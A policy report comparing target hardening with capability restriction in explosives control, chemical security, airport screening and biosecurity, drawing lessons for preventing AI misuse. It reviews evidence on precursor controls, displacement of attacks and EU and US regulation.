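# Hardening Targets or Restricting Capabilities: Lessons for AI Misuse from Explosives Control, Computer Security and Biosecurity

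## What is the difference between hardening a target and restricting a capability?

Target hardening and capability restriction are two ways of preventing people from using a dangerous technology to do harm. Target hardening makes a likely target harder to attack, or limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Examples include locks, blast walls, software patches and vaccines. Capability restriction limits who can obtain the materials, tools, knowledge or services that an attack needs, through measures such as explosives licences and export controls on weapons technology. Governments have tried both approaches against bombs, computer attacks and biological weapons, and they now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI).

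### One bomb, two responses

The United States responded to the Oklahoma City bombing by both hardening targets and restricting capabilities. On 19 April 1995, a domestic terrorist detonated a truck bomb next to the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building and killed 168 people. The bomb was made from fertiliser and other chemicals that were easy to get, according to Security Magazine's *The Interagency Security Committee*.

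The government hardened targets first. President Clinton closed Pennsylvania Avenue in front of the White House to cars, and it was still closed twenty years after the bombing (KPBS, 2015). Six months after the attack, Clinton also created the Interagency Security Committee, which sets security policy for the government's nonmilitary buildings, according to the federal security agency CISA. A decade later, managers of those buildings were surrounding the grounds with fences, concrete posts and large flower pots, and using landscaping to add distance from the street, according to Government Executive's *Built-In Security* (2005).

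Restricting capabilities took longer. Congress did not order controls on the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bomb, until December 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security published a proposed rule in August 2011, according to CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*. Senator Dianne Feinstein had meanwhile tried to restrict knowledge, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. The first draft of her 1995 bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

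A row of concrete posts protects one building against a truck carrying any explosive. A control on fertiliser sales protects every building in the country, but only against bombers who need that fertiliser and have no other way to get it. The measures also inconvenience different people, drivers in the first case and farmers in the second. Which approach is better depends largely on how these differences apply to a particular threat.

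### The misuse chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes the steps by which a misuse leads to harm and calls the sequence the "Misuse Chain". The paper is about AI, but the chain applies equally well to a truck bombing.

The chain starts with someone who intends harm and needs the means to do it. Governments and companies can restrict capabilities at this stage by changing which ones exist and who has them. A developer can train an AI model to be bad at a harmful task, filter its output, or check who its customers are. A government can limit access to the computing power that a model requires. Either can also restrict something other than the AI that the attacker needs. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 used a drug-discovery program on an ordinary laptop to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours. To turn such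 a list into a weapon, someone would still have to make and spread the substance. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that physical controls, such as having chemical suppliers screen their orders, probably matter more than controls on the software.

Next, the attacker acts. Measures at this stage try to keep the act from causing harm or to reduce the damage. Social media companies can slow the spread of a fake video, security teams can repair the flaw an intruder would have used, and posts can keep a truck away from a wall. Target hardening belongs at this stage, but it can also work at the start of the chain, because protection that attackers can see may persuade some of them never to try.

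The response comes after the harm, when courts punish the attacker, companies compensate victims, and officials change the rules. A response can also harden targets against later attacks. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until the student admitted sending them. Partly for that reason, the federal government's comment site now makes visitors pass a test that separates humans from programs.

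Anderljung and Hazell expect measures early in the chain to be less precisely targeted than later ones, because nobody yet knows what a given person will do. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from a professional hired by the network's owner to find weak points. Someone who intervenes later can see what the person actually produced and how they used it. That is a reason to prefer hardening where it protects the target well enough. Restricting the capability makes more sense where hardening is inadequate. Governments try to keep nuclear weapons scarce, for example, because there is little defence against one after launch.

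### What criminologists made of the same pair

Long before anyone applied these two approaches to AI, criminologists grouped them under situational crime prevention, which means reducing opportunities for crime instead of trying to reform offenders. The theory is that offenders weigh effort and risk against reward. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists both target hardening and control of tools and weapons under "Increase the Effort," one of its five categories. Hardening includes steering locks and anti-robbery screens, while controlling tools includes "smart" guns and a ban on selling spray paint to juveniles.

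Both approaches have worked against everyday crime. The Center's guide *Increase the effort of crime* credits screens in London post offices with a 40 percent fall in robberies. As an example of controlling tools, it reports a 25 percent drop in obscene telephone calls after the first commercial use of caller identification, in New Jersey.

Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman applied the approach to terrorism. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), they urged governments to protect vulnerable targets, control terrorists' tools and weapons, and remove the everyday conditions that make attacks possible. In a chapter of a later collection, Freilich and Newman's *Reducing Terrorism through Situational Crime Prevention*, William Clark similarly proposes that analysts of biological attacks study attackers' capabilities, especially their weapons, as well as the likely targets.

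The criminologists show that both approaches work by making an attack take more effort. An attacker who gives up because the building is too well protected has made much the same calculation as one who gives up because the ingredients are too hard to find, so a concrete post can be compared with a sales licence. The Center tells its readers not to worry about which heading a measure belongs under. That is good advice for a police officer looking for ideas, but it does not help anyone comparing the two approaches' track records, because a misclassified measure distorts both.

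### Sorting the hard cases

Restricting a capability denies attackers the means to attack, while hardening a target keeps attackers who have the means from reaching the target or doing it much damage. This distinction is enough to classify most measures.

Guards and fences at a chemical plant can harden a target or restrict a capability, depending on the threat. They harden a target if the danger is a saboteur who wants to blow up the plant, but restrict a capability if the danger is a thief who wants ingredients for a bomb to use elsewhere. In the second case, hardening the site is the means of restricting the capability. Locked freezers in a laboratory that stores dangerous germs restrict a capability in the same way. When the Department of Homeland Security began work on its fertiliser rules, it already had a security programme for high-risk plants that covered more than 300 chemicals.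 Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) noted that the plant programme did not control sales or transfers.

CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site on what works in crime prevention, classes airport metal detectors as target hardening. They protect the aircraft but don't restrict access to weapons, since a passenger whom the guards turn away still owns the gun and can take it elsewhere.

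Writers on AI disagree about how to classify synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check their orders and customers for signs of danger. Screening is a capability restriction because it keeps a material from people who might misuse it. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) accordingly places it under nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond a few holders. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list it as a form of resilience, by which they mean society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as resilience, as does the AI policy researcher Helen Toner in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

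People disagree about whether a control restricts a capability because they have different capabilities in mind. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI systems exist and who can use them from "adaptation", which reduces harm while taking the spread of AI as given. Adaptation includes limiting access to other resources that a harmful act requires. By that definition, a strict control on DNA is adaptation, because it leaves AI models alone. A biosecurity official would call the same control a restriction, because the capability that matters to them is the ability to make a pathogen.

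This report classifies measures by how they affect the attack as a whole, not just the AI used in it. Controls on fertiliser, DNA and AI models are therefore all capability restrictions, though they restrict different capabilities. Resilience is a broader term than target hardening, and some of the measures that AI writers call resilience are capability restrictions.

The label matters because it decides which approach gets the credit. Suppose that screening had stopped several would-be attackers. Anyone who classified screening as resilience would take this as a reason to invest in resilience and worry less about control, even though a control had stopped the attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. Their examples from computer security support this, since payments for reporting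 flaws, safer browsers and better patching all harden targets. In biosecurity, however, two of their four proposals restrict a capability, by screening synthesis orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. Their argument may well hold against limits on AI models, but it cannot count against restriction in general, because their own alternative in biology partly consists of restrictions.

### How attackers react, and what makes a control possible

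In substitution, an attacker switches to another means or kind of attack when the first becomes harder. After British post offices installed barriers against robbery over the counter, some robbers tried sledgehammers, without much success. In displacement, the attacker switches to another target. Britain required steering locks in new cars from 1970, and the share of new cars among all stolen cars fell from 20.9 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973. The overall rate of theft barely changed, because thieves turned to older cars without the locks. Both examples come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*. Criminologists call both reactions "displacement", but separate terms are useful here because controlling one ingredient mainly encourages substitution, while protecting one building encourages displacement as well.

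A thing is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is used in both fertiliser and explosives. A chokepoint is a material, supplier or service that most attackers need and few parties control. Enriched uranium is the standard example, because there is no known easy way to build a nuclear weapon without it. A chokepoint can weaken as more suppliers appear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls DNA synthesis a "critical control point" because it is the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule. A few specialised facilities once did this work, but many commercial providers now offer it, and benchtop machines increasingly do it too.

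### What counts as success

A measure has worked if it led to fewer attacks or less harm, made attacks harder or more expensive, or gave defenders more time, and if the gain was worth what legitimate users gave up.

A count of attacks has to include the kinds that the measure did not address. CrimeSolutions gives the example of airport screening, after which hijackings fell but other kinds of terrorist attack rose. A West German law on motorcycle helmets had a better overall result. From 1980 it made a thief without a helmet easy to spot, and by 1986 motorcycle thefts had dropped from about 150,000 a year to about 50,000. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000 over the same years, which offset only a small part of the drop.

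The German result is more typical than the steering-lock result. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations. Researchers looked for some form of displacement 572 times and found it in 26 percent of cases. In 27 percent, they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond what the measure protected. But these figures come from ordinary crime, and the Center adds that career offenders are more likely to switch than opportunists. A terrorist who has spent months on a plot has more in common with the career offender, so 26 percent probably understates displacement in terrorism. Studies also miss some switching, for instance when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that victims seldom report.

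Counting attacks can't show whether a measure works when attacks are very rare. Ten years without a truck bomb may mean that the barriers worked or that nobody tried, so the other tests matter. Harm can fall even when the number of attacks does not, as when a bomb goes off across the street instead of against the wall. Attacks can also become harder to carry out even when the most determined attackers still succeed. Anderljung and Hazell defend limits on toxin-predicting software by arguing that fewer people could then cause harm, even if some could train their own models.

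The idea of judging a restriction by the time it provides comes from Toner, who calls the interval between an AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". By this standard, a restriction that eventually fails may still have succeeded if defenders used the interval to adapt; otherwise, it only postponed the harm.

Anderljung and Hazell observe that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good uses, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. This applies to hardening too. Closing Pennsylvania Avenue to traffic in front of the White House, for example, also kept out ordinary drivers. Sometimes legitimate users benefit overall. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms had not invested in stopping it. Restrictions mainly burden those who make, sell or buy the dangerous thing, most of whom are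 innocent, while hardening mainly burdens whoever owns the target. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places whose computer systems are poorly defended today.

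## Did controls on bomb ingredients prevent bombings?

Controls on explosives and their ingredients have made bombs slower and harder to build, and at least once they helped police stop an attack. It is much less certain that they reduced the number of bombings. Bombers often switched to another material, and governments rarely collected figures that would show how many gave up instead.

### Northern Ireland

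The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland, changed its explosives each time the government restricted one. *Precursor Chemicals Used to Make Homemade Explosives* (2018), a US National Academies study, describes this sequence. Precursors are ordinary chemicals that people can turn into explosives.

The IRA began bombing around 1971 with dynamite stolen from quarries and mines. When Britain tightened its controls on dynamite, the IRA turned to a weed killer. The government then made manufacturers dilute the weed killer, and the IRA moved on to ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that many farmers in Northern Ireland kept in large quantities. Timothy McVeigh later used the same fertiliser in Oklahoma City.

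This last switch, to fertiliser, made the bombs bigger and too heavy to carry, so the IRA delivered them by vehicle. The committee concludes that the controls on dynamite and weed killer led the IRA to develop the vehicle bomb. The order of events supports this, but shortage is not the only reason to build a huge bomb. The committee's list of attacks includes the 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia, in which the attackers used up to 20,000 pounds of military explosive. Vehicle bombs also had a drawback for the IRA, because barriers and cordons can keep a vehicle at a distance more easily than a bag.

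In 1972 the United Kingdom outlawed possession of the stronger kinds of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Farmers changed to a diluted product, which had failed tests as an ingredient for the IRA's usual mixture. The IRA's chemists soon found a way to use it anyway, but the work took longer, and the least able bomb makers dropped out. Some who carried on did it badly, and one grade of material the authorities found was weaker than the fertiliser it was made from.

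Around 1991 the IRA found an easier way to make bombs from the permitted fertiliser, which it used in four major bombings in England during the 1990s, three in London and one in Manchester. The largest bomb weighed about 4,000 pounds, which the committee describes as roughly equivalent to the Oklahoma City bomb.

The three controls gained very different amounts of time. The IRA had got past the first two by 1972, within about a year of starting its campaign. The fertiliser rule only required farmers to change brands, but it made the IRA's bomb-making harder for about 19 years, which is a considerable success if judged by time gained.

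The fertiliser rule did worse when judged by harm. The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) concludes that Britain's focus on one chemical at a time let the IRA change tactics "while maintaining the amount of damage caused." It also credits the rule with "some limited effect." Both statements could be true if the bomb makers who stopped had never done much damage. But they are judgements about a long campaign, and neither rests on a count of bombs or victims before and after 1972.

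### Why the next group took less time

The Taliban in Afghanistan learned to process fertiliser for bombs as the IRA had, but in years instead of decades. The National Academies committee does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that bomb makers learn from one another. The committee describes another type of homemade explosive that appeared in Pakistan and soon spread to Jordan, Britain, Germany and the United States. Once one group has found a way round a control, later groups may not have to repeat the work, so the same rule is unlikely to gain 19 years again.

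The committee sees a common pattern in how determined groups adapt. They first look for commercial or military explosives. If they can't get those, they look for ingredients they only have to mix. If those are unavailable too, they make them from other materials. Fewer bombers succeed at each successive stage.

The best argument for controls on ingredients is that they can stop an amateur working alone, even if they may not stop an organisation with its own chemists, safe houses and years to experiment. Their effectiveness therefore depends on who is trying to build bombs. The IRA was close to the worst case, and a country whose attackers are mostly lone amateurs could reasonably expect better results from the same rule.

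### What American bombers use

The United States also tightened controls on dynamite in response to the bombings of the 1970s. American bombers first switched to black powder and smokeless powder, which were still easy to buy, rather than to farm chemicals. The IRA could not get such powders in the United Kingdom. The same control led to different substitutes in the two countries because bombers switched to whatever was easiest to get next.

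The powders are still popular with bombers. The National Academies reports that in a substantial majority of the explosives incidents recorded by the US Bomb Data Center, the bomber used commercial explosives, one of the two powders or the kind of material found in fireworks. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 used fireworks material. No control on precursors could have prevented those attacks.

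But a count of incidents gives a small pipe bomb the same weight as a truck bomb. The bombers of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995 made their explosives from precursors. Precursors therefore matter more than their share of incidents suggests, because they let a private person make a very large bomb.

A decade after the US Congress ordered controls on ammonium nitrate alone, the committee still described them as a proposal. It judged that controlling one chemical could not adequately reduce the threat, because bombers had alternatives and had used them in Northern Ireland. It recommended controlling several chemicals together.

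To decide which ones, the committee ranked 28 precursors in three groups by three tests: whether a chemical works in both vehicle bombs and bombs a person can carry, whether bombers have used it before, and whether it works without other specific chemicals. It left out materials that are too common to control, such as diesel, and those that bombers need only in tiny amounts. The committee warned that chemicals in the lower groups could become a priority at any time.

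It also found that American policy had concentrated on the wrong part of the market. Federal rules covered imports, manufacturing, storage and bulk transport, but officials could see little of what was sold in shops and even less of what was sold online. Much of the policy was a response to the truck bombs of the 1990s. The United States had not suffered another major truck bombing since, while bombs small enough to carry had become a substantial share of attacks.

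The committee compared four ways of controlling retail sales. A government could ban sales to private buyers, require a licence, have sellers keep a register of purchases, or leave the law alone and add lighter measures, such as training shop staff to report suspicious customers. The committee "could not identify a dominant option." A stricter rule would keep ingredients from more bombers, but it would also block more lawful sales and push more bombers towards something else.

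Nobody knew enough about that last effect to make the choice. The committee asked how hard an ingredient must be to get before a terrorist switches to another tactic, and whether the new tactic would be more or less dangerous. In Northern Ireland the early switches led to bigger bombs. A would-be bomber who switches to a knife will probably kill fewer people, but one who switches to a gun or a truck may not. The committee cited recent attacks with all three.

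### The European rules

The European Union (EU) has tried three of the committee's four options at once. In July 2011 Anders Breivik, a far-right terrorist, set off a large fertiliser bomb in Oslo. He had used the internet to get ingredients, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018). The Commission, which drafts EU law, had proposed rules on precursors in 2010, but the EU adopted them only in 2013, and they took effect in September 2014. Norway, which is not an EU member, applies them too.

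The 2013 regulation divided precursors into two lists. Private buyers could not have chemicals on the first list above a set concentration, unless their country chose to allow sales under a licence or a register. Professional users were exempt. Anyone could buy the chemicals on the second list. For both lists, businesses had to report suspicious purchases, large losses and thefts to the authorities.

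By February 2018, twelve of the 28 member states had banned private sales of everything on the first list, eight required licences for all of it, and the other eight combined different systems. National officials and businesses described the three systems to the Commission as follows.

| System | What happens at the sale | What officials and businesses reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The seller refuses private buyers | Most uniform enforcement, least work for authorities and firms |
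| Licence | The buyer shows a permit that the authorities granted beforehand | Good balance between security and lawful use, with few applicants |
| Register | The seller records who bought the chemical | Least value for money, useful mainly to investigators after an attack |

Registers are weak against terrorists who expect to die. The Commission reported many cases in which investigators found after an attack that the bombers had bought precursors in several places and registered under their real names.

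Lawful users gave up little. People across the EU had applied for fewer than 1,000 licences since the rules began, and the authorities had granted fewer than 500. Most applicants wanted chemicals to clean swimming pools and hunting trophies or to fuel model cars and aircraft. In one country, hunters switched from a strong product to a weaker one for bleaching trophies. The authorities in another refused 99 percent of requests for one chemical because weaker versions would work.

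These figures are encouraging for anyone designing a restriction, because a dual-use chemical is much easier to control if a harmless version suits its lawful users just as well. The Commission expected most known lawful uses to have such an alternative, although many of the officials and businesses it consulted disagreed.

### Did the European rules reduce attacks?

The Commission's 2018 evaluation has much stronger evidence about sales than about bombings. Seventy percent of the national authorities that reported on the regulation's effectiveness saw a tangible fall in the public's access to precursors. Some manufacturers stopped making the restricted products, and some shops stopped selling them even where the law still allowed it. Researchers who checked large online retailers found almost none of the restricted products, but their sample was small, and other assessments found that such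 products were still easy to buy online.

Terrorist attacks involving precursors, and the deaths in them, rose significantly after 2013. Between November 2015 and May 2017, bombers with homemade explosives took part in attacks that killed at least 195 people and injured more than 1,000, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. The explosive used in all three cities is made with a chemical that the regulation already restricted. In another attack, every ingredient was a product too weak to be restricted.

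This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because the same years brought a wave of jihadist terrorism and there might have been more bombings without the rules. But it does make it hard to accept the conclusion in the Commission's evaluation that the regulation was "a key factor" in reducing access to precursors and in preventing terrorist attacks. Officials' reports support the claim about access, but for the claim about attacks the Commission had only a few cases and no estimate of how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

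The Commission gave several reasons why the regulation's effect was hard to measure. The rules were only a few years old, and some countries had adopted them late. Much of the information about what terrorists used was classified. Other counter-terrorism measures were in force at the same time, so the evaluators looked mainly for signs that the regulation had contributed. They invited 273 businesses to answer a survey, and 24 replied.

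The clearest success came from reporting. In 2015 a shop in Germany told the police about a suspicious purchase of precursors, and the report helped them stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had given a false identity. One member state told the Commission that its police were handling a third fewer cases involving precursors each year.

Restrictions on bomb ingredients can help expose a plot even when a determined buyer can get round them. In the Frankfurt case, the suspect got the chemicals, but the purchase gave the plot away. A bomber who needs something unusual has to ask a stranger for it, and a trained shop assistant may notice. This depends on staff knowing what to look for, and market research in one country found that many retailers did not realise they were selling precursors.

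The Commission's estimates put the cost to businesses at about €17 million a year for training staff and €232 million a year for reporting. One recent bombing had cost more than €100 million, so by a rough calculation the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented two or three such attacks a year. Given the ranges around the estimates, the number could be anywhere from one to four. That is a demanding standard for a measure with one well-documented success, though the calculation omits the costs of public enforcement and any benefit from disrupting smaller plots.

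### What the EU changed in 2019

The EU replaced the regulation in 2019. Authorities must now carry out a security screening, including a criminal background check, before they grant a licence, according to EUbusiness. The new rules also add ammonium nitrate and sulphuric acid to the list of restricted chemicals. Breivik's 2011 attack, which used both, had shown the need for these restrictions eight years earlier.

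The older law caused part of the delay. The European Commission could add a chemical to the reporting list on its own authority, and it added three in 2016. But to restrict a chemical's sale, it had to send a proposal through the full legislative process, which usually took more than a year. By comparison, the Commission found that one group of attackers had needed about two weeks to prepare.

Another gap in the 2013 rules was that they restricted only private individuals, not companies. National investigators found several people who had tried to buy precursors through a business. Norway closed the gap by extending its ban to companies with no professional need for the chemicals, and made sellers register purchases by professionals.

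The European Union's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a new evaluation, but it is unclear whether the European Commission met it. From March to June 2025, the Commission consulted on how effective and costly the rules had been and how serious a threat alternative precursors posed (*Marketing and use of explosives precursors*). It also promised, in *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), to propose new rules during 2026. In January 2026, *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, listed the consultation and an earlier planning note and still described the revision as in preparation.

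Meanwhile, European attackers have found other means. The European Commission wrote in its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 that terrorists had taken up drones and 3D-printed weapons, as well as cheap methods such as knives and driving into crowds. It wants to restrict access to the means of attack further and protect public spaces better. Governments can't restrict kitchen knives and cars the way they restrict bomb ingredients, so stopping the cheapest attacks will depend mostly on protecting public spaces.

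### American chemical plants

The United States had a stronger control further up the supply chain until 2023. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007, applied to plants that held dangerous chemicals in large amounts or high concentrations. The programme was meant to prevent attacks on the plants and theft of their chemicals, so it combined hardening with restriction.

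The government classed about 3,200 of roughly 45,000 American sites with hazardous chemicals as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to correct its failings. They found alarm systems that nobody was monitoring, weak controls over mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

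Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. Since then the owners have decided for themselves how much security their plants need.

The end of the rules could have been a useful natural experiment, comparing the same plants before and after. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects. GAO considered analysing the old inspection records itself but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. Without reliable records, it will be hard to establish how secure the plants were in 2023, let alone whether they have become less secure since.

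CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024, more than a year after the programme lapsed, to 52 a year later. The government's 2025 staff cuts caused the fall, not the lapse itself. The loss of staff has weakened the voluntary help meant to replace the programme, including most of CISA's visits to assess individual sites.

CISA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the biggest loss was the vetting of staff. Under CFATS, the government checked its terrorist watchlist for about 500,000 people with access to sensitive parts of the plants and found 13 matches. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list.

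Thirteen matches is roughly one in 38,000 people. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 a match. Whether that was good value depends on what the 13 would have done, and being on a watchlist does not show that someone was planning an attack. The checks may also have discouraged others from applying for jobs at the plants, but the count would not include them.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, arguing that CISA no longer had the legal framework for it. Industry representatives told GAO that they missed the vetting, which only the government could provide, even though companies usually resent security rules. GAO spoke only to representatives of six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council, so their views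 may not be typical.

### Instructions for making bombs

Governments have had even less success restricting knowledge. Congress narrowed Senator Feinstein's bill on bomb-making instructions to cover only people who knowingly aid a crime, so someone who publishes instructions for the general public without knowing of any planned attack does not break the resulting law.

Most bomb-making information remains in circulation. The National Academies committee described both precursors and the knowledge of how to use them as easy to get, particularly through the internet. The European Commission thought that the growing supply of online manuals had worsened the misuse of precursors.

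European law goes further than American law by letting authorities order websites to remove terrorist content, including instructions for making explosives. The European Commission reported that by December 2025 authorities had issued 2,032 such orders and made more than 97,900 requests for voluntary removal. Those totals cover all terrorist material, including propaganda, and don't measure how many people were kept from finding bomb-making instructions. The Commission plans a shared database of digital fingerprints to stop removed files from reappearing on other sites.

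People who have instructions may still be unable to build a bomb, though. In Northern Ireland some bomb makers failed at a task that others in the same organisation had mastered. In 2018 the European Commission cited a forecast that many fighters returning from foreign wars might bring home knowledge of explosives learned on the battlefield. Even when the recipe is public, a government can still gain something by making the remaining steps difficult, which is one reason to control ingredients.

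### The comparison with illegal drugs

The National Academies committee advised American officials to study controls on the precursors of illegal drugs before settling on a policy for explosives. The comparison is useful because drug makers produce and sell continuously, so a shortage of ingredients can show up in the price and purity of drugs within months. Major bombings are too rare for such a test.

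Drug makers have adapted to controls in much the same way as bombers. When European authorities restricted the usual ingredients, criminal networks increasingly turned to "designer precursors," substitute chemicals with no known lawful use outside research and innovation, according to the European Commission's *Commission cracks down chemical supply behind illegal drugs production*. The IRA was limited to materials that farmers already had, whereas drug producers can obtain a substitute because it is not yet on the list of controlled chemicals.

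The EU has responded by adding nine more drug precursors to its control list, eight for synthetic stimulants called cathinones and one for amphetamine (EUDA, 2026). The EU's drugs agency made its first assessments of such chemicals in 2025, and the controls applied from 18 September 2026. That is quicker than the eight years between the Oslo bombing and the restrictions on Breivik's ingredients, but producers can start looking for the next substitute as soon as the authorities announce an assessment.

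Almost nobody has a lawful use for designer precursors, so a government can ban them without harming farmers, hunters or pool owners, and anyone who orders a large amount attracts suspicion. Bombers have had less reason than drug producers to take that risk, because they can often use ordinary products. They also need far less material and may need to succeed only once, whereas a drug producer has to keep finding new supplies and can be caught each time.

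## Did protecting airports, embassies and city centres reduce attacks or move them?

Protecting a target can lead attackers to choose a different target or kind of attack, just as controlling one bomb ingredient often led bombers to use another. Metal detectors at airports cut hijackings sharply, but some terrorists seem to have turned to kidnapping and assassination. Attackers probably also adapted to the protection of embassies and city centres, but there is little evidence on whether that protection reduced attacks overall.

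### Metal detectors and hijackers

The United States took more than two years to put metal detectors in its airports. President Nixon ordered airlines to use surveillance equipment in September 1970, according to the National Academies. In early 1972 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to screen every passenger, but they could comply by checking passengers against a behavioural profile. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints became standard at the start of 1973.

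Hijackings then fell quickly. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without the new screening the United States would have had 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, a period in which it had 11. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) used detailed records of 828 hijacking attempts worldwide before 1986 to estimate how each new policy changed the rate of further attempts. Their figures imply that the measures of early 1973 lowered this rate by about 61 percent worldwide and about 80 percent for flights from US airports. Attempts also failed more often, and on flights from US airports the chance of success fell from 30 percent to 5 percent.

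The 1972 rule had no such effect on US flights. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers noticed the metal detectors and the police but not the earlier checks. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) report in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that Landes similarly found no deterrent effect from undercover armed marshals on board. Both results suggest that protection deters best when attackers can see it.

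Making hijackings fail also helped prevent later attempts, because hijackers copied one another. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came faster after a cluster of successful hijackings. They cite an earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States between 1968 and 1972 led to an average of two more attempts.

Most hijackers were not terrorists, however. Many wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. Dugan and colleagues classed only 123 of the attempts as terrorist, and found that the 1973 measures had no statistically significant effect on those. This is only weak evidence that the measures failed against terrorists. The estimated drop was still nearly half, compared with 63 percent for other hijackers, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Neither drop can be attributed to metal detectors alone, because three measures began so close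 together in early 1973 that the researchers had to treat them as one.

### What terrorists did instead

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Enders and Sandler (1993) looked at several kinds of attack together to find out whether terrorists gave up or did something else. They used quarterly data for 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country through the victims, the attackers or the location.

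Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind. With a term added for a new policy, its simplest form is:

y(t) = a + A·y(t−1) + c·D(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) lists the number of attacks of each kind in quarter t, such as hijackings, kidnappings and assassinations. The constant a sets the starting level, and the table of numbers A describes how last quarter's attacks of each kind affect this quarter's attacks of every kind. D(t) is 0 before the policy begins and 1 afterwards, so c is the immediate change in each kind of attack. e(t) is unexplained variation. The long-run effect can differ from c because a change in one kind of attack affects the others in later quarters, as described by A.

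Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But assassinations and kidnappings increased, as did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage. Gaibulloev and Sandler estimated that the detectors immediately reduced hijackings by just over twelve per quarter and increased other kinds of hostage-taking by about four per quarter, with the increase reaching just over five in the long run.

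By those figures, terrorists replaced fewer than half of the lost hijackings with other hostage-taking. But a later version of the analysis found that attacks that killed or injured someone rose by about nine a quarter at first and twelve a quarter in the long run. Hijackings before 2001 generally caused few casualties, so terrorists who abandoned them for bloodier methods could do more harm with fewer attacks.

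Metal detectors probably did not cause all of this increase. The equation counts every lasting change that began in early 1973 as an effect of the detectors, and terrorists may have been growing more violent for other reasons. The fall in hijackings is also hard to reconcile with Dugan and colleagues' data. Twelve fewer hijackings a quarter would add up, within three years, to more than all the terrorist hijackings they counted. The economists' data must therefore include many hijackings by people whom Dugan and colleagues did not class as terrorists. Hijackers who wanted to get to Cuba were unlikely to turn to assassination when airport security tightened.

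### Adding up the attacks

The most thorough review of the evidence is *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), written for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. It found more than 20,000 works on terrorism, but only seven evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with even a moderately strong method. Five of the seven covered airport security.

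| What the findings concern | Average change in attacks per period | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Airport security: hijackings | −6.25 | Yes |
| Airport security: other attacks | +6.8 | Yes |
| Airport security: all findings together | −0.96 | No |
| Protection of embassies and diplomats | −0.45 | No |

The table can't establish Lum and colleagues' claim that the good and bad effects of airport security cancel each other out, because its figures are averages, not totals. One finding might concern assassinations, another hostage-taking and another the number of attacks with deaths. If screening increased several kinds of attack, the total rise could be larger than the average. It could also be smaller than the sum of the separate findings, because they overlap, and an assassination also counts as an attack with a death. In addition, one study measured change by the month and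 the others by the quarter. Lum and colleagues warn that they combined the results only for illustration.

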